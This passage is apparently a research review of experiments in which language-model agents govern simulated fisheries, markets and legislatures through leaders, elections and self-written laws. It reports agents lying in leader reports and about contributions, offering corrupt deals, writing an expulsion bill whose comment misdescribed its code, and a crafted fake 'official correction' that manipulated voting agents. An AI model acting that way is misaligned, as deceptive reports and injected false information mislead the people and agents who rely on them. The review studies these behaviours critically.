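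Researchers still need to check that the measure works. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) tested whether language models seek power when they administer a computer system. Azarm and Wei used human annotations to correct their automatic ratings. They also tested the method on models explicitly prompted to seek power, and it detected every case. Without such prompts, the corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5% across models. If ordinary agents in a parliament seek power as rarely, a charter will have little to reduce, and the large effect in *Democracy-in-Silico* will turn out to depend on its personas. The new experiment should therefore include ordinary characters as well as traumatised ones. Researchers should also check that the characters keep to their roles, because in *Can AI agents make law?*, the agents meant to be adversaries agreed with everyone in two of the model families.

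Each condition would need many runs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* used 30 per condition in its case studies and treated each run as one observation. Four conditions would therefore require 120 runs, or about 20,000 agent turns if each of the 17 agents acts once per session. Using the same 30 seeds in every condition would give each constitution the same starting characters and crises. Thirty runs would still give an imprecise estimate for a yes-or-no outcome. If emergency powers outlast the crisis in half of them, the true rate could plausibly be up to 18 percentage points higher or lower.

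The crises should vary as well, because a constitution that works in one situation can fail in another. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, found that one constitution produced the best results in a game where players contribute to a shared pool. When they changed the game so that each contribution destroyed value, the same constitution produced the worst results of the three options they tested, behind having no constitution. A charter that tells legislators to seek consensus might work well in a budget dispute that can wait a week, but badly when the water will run out tomorrow.

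## Elected leaders managing a shared resource

In a simulated fishery, the agents' decisions change their world because the program removes every fish they catch, whereas the legislators in *Democracy-in-Silico* argued about water that the program never divided. A fishery is a commons, a shared resource that regrows if people use it sparingly and collapses if they overuse it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that communities ruin a commons unless a government regulates it or private owners divide it up. Elinor Ostrom later showed that some communities manage a commons well under their own rules. Several research groups have tested whether language-model agents can do the same, and whether giving them a leader helps.

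### The arithmetic of the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, turned the problem into a game called GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program removes the fish and publishes each agent's catch, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the ceiling:

next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

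If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and the run ends. Otherwise it lasts 12 months.

From a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month for ever, because the 50 tons they leave behind double to 100. That is 10 tons each. Taking slightly more is enough to ruin the lake:

| Catch per agent | Stock at the start of each month | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 every month | 600 tons in 12 months |
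| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30, then empty | 195 tons |
| 15 tons | 100, 50, then empty | 125 tons |

If each agent takes 15 tons, the group removes 75 and leaves 25, which double to 50. To take the same amount the next month, the agents would need 75 tons, but only 50 are left.

An agent can still gain by being greedy. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake starts the next month with 80 tons, and to refill it the group must cut its catch from 50 tons to 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent comes out 6 tons ahead and each of the others loses 4.

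Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, in groups without a leader, on the fishery and on two other versions of the game with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Many smaller models used it up in the first month. Groups survived four months longer on average when the program added one sentence telling agents how much each could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount.

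Newer results look better, though they come from an easier game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026), four agents share a pool of money that also doubles after each round. Five of the six models that Borah reports in detail kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. One of the five was GPT-4o, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Borah also pays each agent a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point directly but loses 0.75 from its share, so taking more is much less tempting than in GovSim.

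### An election every month

Faulkner and colleagues added elections to GovSim to make AgentElect. Their main version has eight agents and lasts six months. Each month the program multiplies the remaining fish stock by a random number between 1 and 3 (2 on average) instead of always doubling it, which makes it harder to choose a safe quota. If each agent takes 6.25 tons, the group leaves 50 tons, and the lake fails to refill in half of all months. At 5 tons each, it still fails to refill in a third of them.

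At the start of each month, the candidates are prompted to write agendas that give their principles for sustainable fishing and explain how they would allocate and enforce quotas. The voters then read the agendas in random order and choose a leader by plurality, and the program breaks ties at random.

Next comes the harvest. Every agent, including the leader, privately decides how much to catch after seeing the winner's agenda. The quota is only a stated rule, so nothing stops an agent from exceeding it. (In Rehm's version of the fishery, agents can pass laws that the program carries out.)

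The program then shows only the leader the true catches and the remaining stock, and the leader writes a public report. The leader can lie, although the true figures become public later. In one sample report, a competitive leader correctly listed everyone's catch, a total of 144 tons from a lake that held 100. It then doubled the 100 tons before subtracting the catch and announced that 56 tons were left, when the lake was empty. Faulkner and colleagues present this as an attempt to deceive, but a model could also make this mistake unintentionally.

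Finally, the leader opens a discussion of up to 50 messages, and the agents store what they have learned for the next month.

### Gains compared with what?

The experiment compares three arrangements. Groups without a leader consist of eight neutral voters. Groups with a fixed leader have seven neutral voters and a leader who is altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. Groups with elections have four voters and four candidates, and the slate of candidates is balanced, leans altruistic or leans competitive.

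Faulkner and colleagues ran each of these eight kinds of group with ten seeds under both the honest prompt and the one that allowed deception. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and added a 20-agent version with GPT-4.1, for a total of 640 runs.

The paper reports that elected leadership raised social welfare, meaning the group's total catch, by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. Compared with the average fixed leader, the gains were 16.7% and 35.47%.

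The paper's own tables give smaller gains over having no leader. They cover eight combinations of model, prompt and group size, with the same number of runs in each, so a simple average should match the overall result. It gives these figures:

| Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Months survived (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 141 | 2.6 |
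| Fixed, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 |
| Elected | 172 | 4.7 |

On these averages, elections raised the catch by 43% and survival time by 58%. Averaging the eight percentage gains in survival instead gives 122%, mostly because survival rose from 1 month to 5.6 months in one 20-agent setting. The gains are large either way, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

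The averages also combine groups with two different problems. Most leaderless groups fished too much, and a group that empties the lake in the first month ends with a catch of exactly 100 tons. Leaderless Gemini groups with the honest prompt fished too little. Their lake lasted 5.9 months on average, but they caught only 114 tons, or about 2.4 tons per agent per month. With elections, the lake lasted about as long and the catch rose to 213 tons. In those groups, leadership seems to have helped by making agents less cautious rather than by curbing overfishing.

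### What the election adds

Besides an election, a leaderless group in AgentElect lacks an agenda, a quota proposed before the harvest, a report and someone to open the discussion. Any of these could explain the gain under elected leaders. The agenda is the most likely cause, because the prompt asks candidates for sustainable quotas and their answers often include a figure, such as 40 tons in total or 5 each. In GovSim, one sentence about a safe catch extended survival by months in groups without a leader.

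Comparing elected leaders with fixed ones removes most of these differences, because fixed leaders also write agendas and reports. Elections appear to help much less in this comparison. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader caught more than groups with elections in seven of the eight settings. The average for fixed leaders is low largely because a quarter of them are competitive. When competitive fixed leaders are excluded, the advantage of elected leaders shrinks to about 3% in catch and 5% in survival time.

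Elections can still be useful, since avoiding bad leaders is one of their main purposes. On these results, a company that knows which of its agents is prosocial would do better to appoint it. If it doesn't know, an election offers some protection against choosing badly.

Even this comparison is confounded, because the groups have different members. A competitive candidate who loses an election keeps fishing. In GPT-4o's balanced groups with the honest prompt, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 tons a month, nearly twice the average sustainable share. A group with a fixed prosocial leader has no such member. Competitive candidates may therefore make elections look less effective in the table than they are, or altruistic candidates, who often take very little, may make them look more effective.

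Two further conditions would help settle this. One would keep the same four candidates and four voters but choose the leader by lot each month, so that only the election changed. The other would give a leaderless group the text of a sensible agenda, to test whether the group needs a leader.

### Who wins, and why it is easy to tell

The voters nearly always chose prosocial or altruistic candidates. In balanced groups of eight, these candidates usually won at least three of the four votes, while competitive candidates often got none. Gemini 2.5 Flash voters were the main exception, giving individualistic candidates substantial support under some conditions, particularly when the prompt allowed deception.

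Faulkner and colleagues see this as a sign of rational voting, but voters needed little judgement to reject the individualist candidates. Candidates had instructions to keep their social value orientation secret, yet one individualist's public agenda listed "Maximize Personal Gain" as its first principle and "Divide and Conquer" as part of its quota policy. Another, who had permission to deceive, promised to look for opportunities to "bend the rules in my favor without getting caught".

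These elections are weak evidence about whether voters can recognise a selfish leader, because human politicians rarely publish their bad intentions. They do suggest that these models are poor at hiding a selfish persona when writing a manifesto. A company shouldn't rely on this weakness, because a more capable model might write the same agenda as a prosocial candidate and then take half the fish in the lake.

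### Selfish leaders on Mars

Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, found that groups did better under less altruistic leaders. They simulated Port of Mars, a game that researchers had already run with human players. Five settlers share a port whose health starts at 100 and falls by 25 points each round. Each settler gets ten coins a round to spend on the port, where each coin restores one point of health, or on resources for personal goals. Random events can cause further damage. Everyone loses if the port's health reaches 0. Otherwise, the settler with the most points after nine rounds wins.

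The settlers, all running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, had social value orientations of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The researchers made one of them leader, varied who knew about it, and ran 50 games of each variant. In every variant, the port survived less often as the leader's concern for others increased.

Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders got others to contribute. One leader with an angle of −15° told the group that "the Port's health comes first", then privately planned to contribute a minimal amount. An altruistic leader already contributes about seven coins out of ten, so leadership can't increase its contribution much.

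The explanation is plausible, but the program is a poor test of persuasion. A single call to the language model, with every settler's personality in the prompt, generates both the leader's speech and the replies, so no independent agent has to be persuaded during the meeting. The settlers decide separately only afterwards, when each reads a summary.

Having a leader may not have helped much either. The port survived in about 83% of games when everyone knew who the leader was, and in about 67% when only the leader knew or when everyone except the leader knew. With the same five personalities and no leader, it survived in 81%.

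The Port of Mars result conflicts with AgentElect less than it appears to, because the two setups differ. In Port of Mars, the same five personalities are always present, and only the officeholder changes. In AgentElect, adding a fixed competitive leader also adds a competitive fisherman to a group that would otherwise have none, so the damage may come mostly from the leader's fishing rather than its leadership.

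A selfish agent can also do more harm in the lake game, where it can take everything. On Mars, if a leader contributes nothing, the other four can still add as many as 40 points a round, more than enough to offset the regular loss of 25.

Borah's experiment shows that limiting how much a leader can take matters more for some models than for others. In one version, a "boss" acts after the three other agents and sees what they took, but can take no more than $30 a round, the same limit as everyone else. In another, a "king" can take everything that remains. The other agents don't elect the boss or the king and can't remove them. GPT-5 groups lasted all 12 rounds in every run under a boss and in none under a king, while GPT-4o groups survived under both.

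### Managers who can punish

AgentElect's leaders can only propose and report, but the managers in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) can reward and punish. The game has five agents and no stock that can collapse. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.32 to the contributor.

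The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the other agents see only the total. Each token the manager spends on punishment takes three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target three. In the version with elections, the agents vote every five rounds, after speeches and private messages. Seyedin and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

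They report that Grok refused to cooperate on its own but cooperated fully once a manager could punish it, with cooperation rising from 16% to 100%. This comparison has the same flaw as the one between elected leaders and no leader, because the groups with managers could also talk and the groups at 16% could not. When Grok's groups could talk but had no manager, cooperation was 95%. Qwen reached 62% with talk alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager, depending on how the group chose one. Most of the improvement seems to have come from talking.

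These percentages also rest on a lenient definition of cooperation, which counts any contribution above zero. They are unstable too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash groups with no manager and no communication cooperated in 96% of turns in one experiment and 55.5% in another. Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five trials per condition, report no measure of variation, and warn readers not to rely on small differences.

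That warning applies to their ranking of fixed managers first, elected managers second and rotating managers third. Across the six models, agents gained an average of 302 tokens under fixed managers, 295 under elected managers and 299 under rotating managers. These differences are too small to show that any of the three works best.

### Paid office and hidden punishment

The findings on corruption come from varying managers' pay. When managers earned nothing extra, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at rates of 20.0 and 12.0 per 100 agent turns. With a salary of five tokens a round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26.0. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also offered deals, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2, while GPT-4o offered none. When the job cost three tokens a round instead, agents offered fewer deals.

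Seyedin and colleagues describe this as power-seeking, but the agents seem to be seeking money. Their prompt told them to maximise their own earnings, and they campaign harder for a paid job and less for a costly one. Some of the deals also look fairly innocent. In one, Claude asks for a vote and promises to reward agents who cooperate, which is an ordinary campaign promise. The researchers haven't checked their classification of private messages against human judgement. The result still matters to anyone who gives agents a role with extra resources, because a model that makes no deals without that incentive may start making them with it.

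The visibility of punishments had a smaller effect. The researchers counted a lie when an agent's contribution differed substantially from what it had announced. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never lied when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, but they lied in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of the messages that made a promise when punished agents could see only that they had lost tokens. Qwen lied in about 21% in both conditions. The first three models all lied less when punishments were public, but with so few trials, differences this small could be due to chance.

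The elections almost never removed anyone. Groups made up of one model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in 4 out of 48. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that changes of leadership require a mixture of models, but there were too few elections to show this. If groups of one model also had a 4-in-48 chance of changing managers at each election, they would still go 27 elections without a change about one time in ten.

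Keeping the manager may have been reasonable. In mixed groups with elected managers, at least 99% of turns included a contribution, so voters had little reason to complain. In groups where all agents used the same model, every challenger was a copy of the incumbent. To test whether agents can remove a bad leader, researchers would have to give them one, such as a manager instructed to punish the highest contributors, and a challenger with a better record.

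## Agents that write and vote on their own laws

Voters in AgentElect could choose a leader, but the leader's quota was not binding and nobody could change the fishery's rules. Rehm's GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery, lets five agents change the rules by writing laws as short computer programs and voting on them. The simulation then carries out any law that passes, including one that expels a member.

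In earlier simulations, agents did not vote on laws that were then enforced. In NomicLaw, agents voted on laws that never took effect, and in the town built by Wang and colleagues, a separate model rewrote the law without consulting the residents bound by it. Niranjani and colleagues had six agents start with a blank constitution and adopt amendments by majority vote every ten turns, but compliance was voluntary.

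Those self-written rules raised the groups' score in the shared-pool game slightly, by 0.048 on Kumar and colleagues' scale of 0 to 0.6, while a constitution from an automatic search raised it by 0.138. But when contributions destroyed value, the agents' own rules did best, because the agents could see the new incentives when they wrote the rules.

Niranjani and colleagues also report that no group proposed punishment in 30 runs, and infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to penalise their own members. However, one of the rules they print is a 5% penalty for contributing too little, so the result holds only for proposals that agents pay to punish one another. GovSim-SelfGovern is a better test of whether groups are reluctant to penalise their members, because its program enforces the penalties that agents enact.

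### A law as a short program

After each round's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to a ceiling, as in GovSim. Each agent needs 7 units a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently. A run lasts up to twelve rounds, and a single language model plays all five agents.

In each round the agents fish, hold a discussion, and may then each propose one law. A simple law, invented here as an example, might look like this:

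```python
def share_the_lake(world):
    for agent in world.agents:
        agent.catch_cap = world.capacity / 2 / 5
    return world
```

As long as the lake's ceiling is 100, this limits each agent to 10 units. Other laws can fine agents, move money between their accounts and a common treasury, or expel an agent by switching it from active to inactive.

Before the vote, a checker runs the law on a copy of the world. It rejects a law that creates or destroys resources, overdraws the treasury or leaves nobody in the game. The author sees the error and gets two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary, written by the same model, and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not the code. A majority enacts the law, which then runs in every later round until the agents repeal it.

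The checker also rejects any catch limit that would leave an agent below 7 units. If the ceiling fell to 56, the law above would allow 5.6 units each, and the checker would reject it. Agents therefore can't pass a law that makes everyone go a little hungry. When fish run short, their laws can only move resources around, expel someone or let the lake run down. The experimenter chose this restriction, and it makes expulsion more tempting than it would be in a village where everyone could eat a little less.

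The trial run tests a law only against the present state of the world. One group enacted a law that topped up poor agents' accounts without deducting the money from the treasury. It passed the trial run because no account was low at the time, but the program cancelled the payment each time the law later triggered it.

### Enough fish, barely enough, and too few

Together, the five agents need 35 units a round, or 420 over twelve rounds. In the easiest of the three environments, the lake's capacity stays at 100 units and the sustainable catch is 50, as in GovSim.

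In the second, the ceiling soon falls to 65, which lowers the sustainable catch to 32.5. The sustainable catch over all twelve rounds totals exactly 420, so everyone can survive if the group saves the early surplus.

In the third, which Rehm calls fatal, the ceiling falls to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, and the same calculation gives about 380. Four agents taking 7 units each could fish a full lake indefinitely, but with five the stock drops from 56 to 42 and then to 14, enough for two of them.

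The main measure is whether a group reaches the end of round twelve without anyone starving. Expulsion doesn't count as starvation, so a group that expels four of its five members can still succeed. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families.

When fish were plentiful, 30 of the 40 groups that could make laws succeeded (75.0%), compared with 21 of the 40 that could not (52.5%). Rehm paired the runs by seed. In 15 pairs only one group succeeded, and in 12 of those it was the group that could make laws. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance with a probability of .035. But this was one of six tests, covering two measures of survival in three environments, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will look impressive by chance. Correcting for this raises the probability to .211.

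The improvement is therefore suggestive at best. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for four of the nine extra successes, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one with laws. The groups with laws also received an extra prompt in each round that explained how the lake works. Researchers could separate the effect of the laws from that of the prompt by adding groups that draft and vote on laws that never take effect.

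Laws did not significantly improve success rates when fish were scarce. In the second environment, 5.0% of groups succeeded whether or not they had laws. In the fatal environment, no group succeeded without laws, and one in 40 succeeded with them.

### Reasoning, a treasury and a ruler

Rehm tried three additions in the fatal environment. The first was extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The second was a treasury that started with 100 units, which agents could spend only by passing a law. The third was a single ruler who could enact any valid proposal without a vote and whom the checker protected from expulsion.

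| Fatal environment, 40 runs each | Runs without starvation | Agents left after round 12, out of 200 | Laws enacted per run | Expulsion bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 | 18 | none | none |
| Majority vote | 1 | 18 | 3.7 | 5 of 147 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 11 | 33 | 10.6 | 47 of 156 |
| Majority vote with a treasury | 11 | 56 | 5.0 | 5 of 49 |
| Single ruler | 6 | 19 | 3.3 | 32 of 32 |

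Extended reasoning and the treasury each raised the success rate to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning expelled members, whereas ten of the eleven with a treasury kept all five members because its 100 units more than covered the shortage. Many more members survived with the treasury than with extended reasoning. But the treasury didn't help every model, and all eleven of its successes came from three of the eight models.

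Rehm reports that extended reasoning made expulsion bills more likely to pass, raising their pass rate from 3.4% to 30%. Rehm also says that reasoning increased the number of these bills, but the number only rose from 147 to 156, and they made up about 23% of all bills in both cases. Agents with extended reasoning passed more bills of every kind, including 87% of catch limits, up from 33%. They also lost more members than they needed to. Fifteen of their groups had anyone left at the end, with about two agents each, although the lake could have fed four.

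The single ruler succeeded in 15.0% of runs, not significantly more than majority voting (p = .062). The rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating power. Rehm suggests testing a ruler with extended reasoning.

### Bills that their own authors rejected

Across the three environments, groups without any of these additions proposed 2,171 laws and enacted 531. They passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits and 23.4% of proposed welfare laws. About one in six proposed laws would have expelled someone named on the ballot, and only 1.6% of those passed.

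Agents that wrote expulsion bills almost never put a victim's name in the code. They wrote general rules, for example that the most recent arrivals must leave, and learned from a trial run which agents the rule would expel. In the fatal environment, agents without extended reasoning voted for expulsion bills they had written 66.1% of the time when the trial run's list included only other agents, and 18.9% of the time when it included them.

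Rehm concludes that the vote was the bottleneck, since agents drafted laws that could have saved the group and then rejected them. This is only partly convincing, because many of the bills were bad. In the fatal environment under ordinary voting, 118 bills named the agents to be expelled, and 91 of these would have expelled at least two. A full lake could feed four agents, so some votes against these bills may have been sensible.

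Only one of the 91 passed. A group running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted 3–2 to expel four of its five members. All three votes in favour came from members who were expelled, including the agent that wrote the proposal. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. That run was majority voting's only success in the fatal environment.

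### One law on many ballots

Some expulsion bills applied only under a condition that didn't yet hold, such as very low stock, so nobody left in the trial run. Among the groups that voted in the fatal environment, these deferred bills passed 34.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for bills that named a victim.

This does not show that the preview caused the difference. The two kinds of bill came from different groups at different times, when the lake was in different states. Most of the deferred bills also made an immediate change, often to a catch limit, and agents may have voted for that part. Healthier groups might also have written more of one kind of bill than the other.

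To rule out such explanations, Rehm tested voting outside the game. A program sent the models the same law, description of the lake and voting instructions thousands of times, changing one element at a time, so any consistent change in the votes came from that element. The first of these experiments, the frozen ballot, used a law that expelled one named agent, either the voter or a peer. It tested each law at three levels of scarcity and with twelve versions of the prompt, eleven of which began with an added note. Eight models, each run with and without extended reasoning, voted five times on every combination of target, scarcity and prompt, which produced 5,760 ballots.

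Without a note, agents accepted their own expulsion on 4% of ballots when fish were plentiful and 34% in the fatal environment. In the fatal environment, the rate rose to 91% with a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note about self-interest.

Each note is a paragraph, although Rehm's abstract attributes this swing to a single sentence. The communal note says that it is a virtue to enact hard rules that make a fellow agent leave, and that personal sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game". Rehm acknowledges that the effect is therefore an upper bound on what framing can do. The effect also resembles that of a persona, since a model told what to value votes accordingly.

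In another comparison, approval of a peer's expulsion, averaged over all three levels of scarcity, was 50.0% with no note, 39.6% with a note warning that the expelled agent would not survive for long, and 22.5% with a note requiring due process. The lower approval with the due-process note may not mean that agents care more about procedure than about death. That note allowed expulsion only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, and the bill met none of these conditions, so agents that voted no may have been following the rule. A fairer test would include a bill that met the conditions.

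Extended reasoning made votes more sensitive to whether expulsion would achieve anything. In the five models that allowed a direct comparison, it lowered approval of expulsion by 2.0 percentage points when fish were plentiful and raised it by 13.7 points in the fatal environment. This fits the greater willingness to expel members in the full games. However, each ballot was a single prompt outside any game, so an agent that volunteered to leave never left.

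Changing only one element of a prompt does not always isolate that element's effect, because the change can also alter what the model assumes about everything the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked a model whether it would buy various groceries and changed only the price. When the price rose, the model also assumed that competing products cost more and that it had paid more last time. Its simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, while demand among 991 real people fell throughout. Rehm's ballots leave out less, because they specify the stock and each agent's needs, but a voter might still assume that an agent facing immediate expulsion had done something to deserve it.

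### Who goes, and when

The second experiment used a law that a group had enacted. When the stock fell to a certain level, the law limited everyone's catch to what they needed to survive, then expelled any agent whose last catch and savings came to less than 7 units. By changing the stock level that triggered the law, Rehm could make it expel someone at once, so that the preview named the victim, or only if the stock later fell to 10 units. A matching pair of harmless laws helped the struggling agent instead of expelling it.

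When the law expelled an agent at once and the preview named the victim, agents approved it on 8.3% of ballots, compared with 60.1% for a harmless version that helped the agent instead. When the effect was deferred, they approved the expulsion on 54.7% of ballots and the harmless version on 63.0%. Expelling an agent instead of helping it therefore lowered approval by 51.9 points when the law took effect at once, but by only 8.3 points when it was deferred.

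Changing the threshold changes both the law and the ballot, so this comparison mixes two effects. To separate them, Rehm ran a follow-up that independently varied when the expulsion happened and whether the victim was named. When the expulsion was immediate and the victim unnamed, the preview stated only that one agent would be expelled. When the expulsion was deferred and the victim named, the ballot added a truthful line identifying who would be expelled if the stock fell that far.

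| Approval of the law | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Expulsion only if stock falls to 10 | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Naming the victim lowered approval by about 6 points for an immediate expulsion and 22 for a deferred one. The law is the same in each row, so these differences come only from the ballot. Deferring the expulsion had a larger effect, raising approval by 40 points without a name and 24 with one, but it also changes what the law does. A voter may reasonably prefer an expulsion that might never happen. In the full games, 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim came from runs in which the group then expelled someone, compared with 24 of the 66 deferred laws. Rehm's claim that the form of a choice matters more than agents' ethical beliefs is therefore too strong if it rests on the gap between 8.3% and 54.7% approval.

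The deferred law was also much less useful. A lake with 10 units can't feed two agents for one round, so the law would expel agents too late. Groups in the full games seem to have had the same problem. All seven that first expelled someone within the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. The sample is small, and groups that acted early may have been in better shape anyway.

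Naming reduced approval mostly through self-protection. When a deferred law named the voter, approval fell from 53.8% to 15.3%. When it named a peer, approval fell from 56.1% to 50.6%, a difference that chance could explain.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) cites Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 argument that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on general rules if they don't know how they themselves will fare. Agents approved the unnamed, deferred law about equally often whether it would expel them or a peer, which seems to fit that argument. But the voters had enough information to work out who would be expelled, and apparently didn't use it. The ballot also listed every agent's latest catch, and only one agent had fallen short of 7 units.

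The agents did notice that the law could expel someone. Two thirds of those voting on the deferred law mentioned the expulsion in their written reasons, and 80% did when they saw the full code instead of the summary. Seeing the code lowered approval of the deferred law from 74.3% to 35.4% and of the immediate one from 12.3% to 4.2%. Rehm writes that this did not close the gap between the two laws. The ratio of their approval rates rose from six to one to eight to one, but the difference halved from 62 percentage points to 31. Approval of the harmless laws fell by almost as much, so code seems to have made the agents warier of laws in general.

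People also find unpleasant policies easier to accept when they start later. In *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) describe an experiment in which participants were more supportive of measures such as a limit on ocean fishing if they would take effect in the distant future. In another study they review, regular donors who had agreed to give more raised their donations by 32% more if the increase began in two months instead of one. Ballot wording also affects people's support for a policy. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned different wordings of five policies affecting minority rights, and approval moved by 5 to 8 points.

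Rehm's agents responded to delay in the same direction, but they are poor evidence of how strongly people respond to it. A fishing limit that is certain to begin in a few years is different from an expulsion that may never happen, and nobody has tested Rehm's ballots on human voters.

### Power over the ballot

The experiments are direct evidence that whoever designs the ballot for a group of AI agents has some power over the result, even if every agent votes freely and the program counts correctly. An agent that wants to expel a rival could write the expulsion as a rule for a future emergency. The preview would then show no one being expelled, and the other agents would be more likely to agree. The same could happen in a company where agents review one another's code or policies, if the reviewers see only what a change would do today.

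Because the laws are programs, a designer can partly prevent this. The checker could run each proposal in several possible futures, including one with a nearly empty lake, and list who would leave in each. These runs would also have caught the welfare law that did not debit the treasury. The design should also prevent agents from writing the only summary of their own bills, since the author of the supposed lottery could have described it to voters as fair.

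The voters also need to know which information to trust. In a small exploratory test, Rehm had a program search for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to approve a pointless expulsion when fish were plentiful. The most effective message posed as an official correction and falsely claimed that fish had run short and that the victim had agreed to leave and would receive support. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. An agent that believed the message had good reason to change its vote, so the remedy is to control who can add official information to the ballot.

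The size of these effects in other settings is uncertain. The models differed enormously: Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the deferred law on all 60 of its ballots, and GPT-5.4 Nano on one. Deferral raised approval in seven of the eight models, so the evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its average size. Each ballot experiment also used only one law, and small changes of format can affect results. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

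Each full game had one resource, open ballots and five agents that were copies of one model. Rehm did not test secret ballots, which might matter if agents hesitate to vote openly against another agent. Larger groups and groups that mix models could also behave differently.

The games also had no constitution in the usual sense. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* defines one as a set of higher rules that govern how agents make ordinary laws and are harder to change than those laws. In GovSim-SelfGovern, agents could never amend the checker's rules, and any three of them could pass any other law, including one that expelled the other two. A next experiment could require four votes to expel a member and three for other laws, with a unanimous vote needed to change that requirement. Deferred expulsions should also need four votes, or agents could avoid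 the higher threshold by writing bills that expel a member in a future emergency.

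## Telling the effect of the rules from the effect of the model

In Rehm's ballot experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 always approved the deferred expulsion law and GPT-5.4 Nano almost never did, so a researcher who tested only one model and assumed the other would vote the same way would have been badly wrong.

Chupilkin changed the rules of a market while holding the agents and their payoffs fixed. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the language model behind the residents of a simulated town, with the same starting rules each time.

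### Four models in five markets

Chupilkin tested three other standard markets besides the call market and bilateral bargaining. In a posted-offer market, each seller names a price, and each buyer accepts one of the prices or passes. In a posted-bid market, the buyers name the prices and the sellers choose. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order, and each may accept the best offer so far, post its own offer or pass.

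This table gives the percentage of the possible gains that each model captured in each market. Each model's average is the simple mean of its five results.

| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
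| Posted-bid market | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

The market averages span about 32 points and the model averages about 24, so the choice of market seems to matter somewhat more. But that depends on what Chupilkin included. Without bilateral bargaining, the market averages would span only 22 points.

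The averages also don't show the most important result, which is that Gemini's performance relative to the other models varied by market. Gemini's average is 1.0 point below the overall average, so if each model had a fixed level of skill and each market a fixed level of difficulty, it would score 1.0 point below the average for each market. That predicts 70.5% in the double auction, where Gemini scored 35.2%, and 55.4% in bilateral bargaining, where it scored 81.0%.

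The effect of the trading rule depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Gemini's agents captured nearly all the gains that random pairing allows in bilateral bargaining (about 84% on average), but they did poorly in the double auction. One possible reason is that they opened with cautious prices. Each agent gets only one turn per round, so a seller who arrives first and asks too much can't lower the price later in the round and may miss a trade. Chupilkin did find more cautious pricing in double auctions, but he pooled the four models in that analysis, so it doesn't explain Gemini's result.

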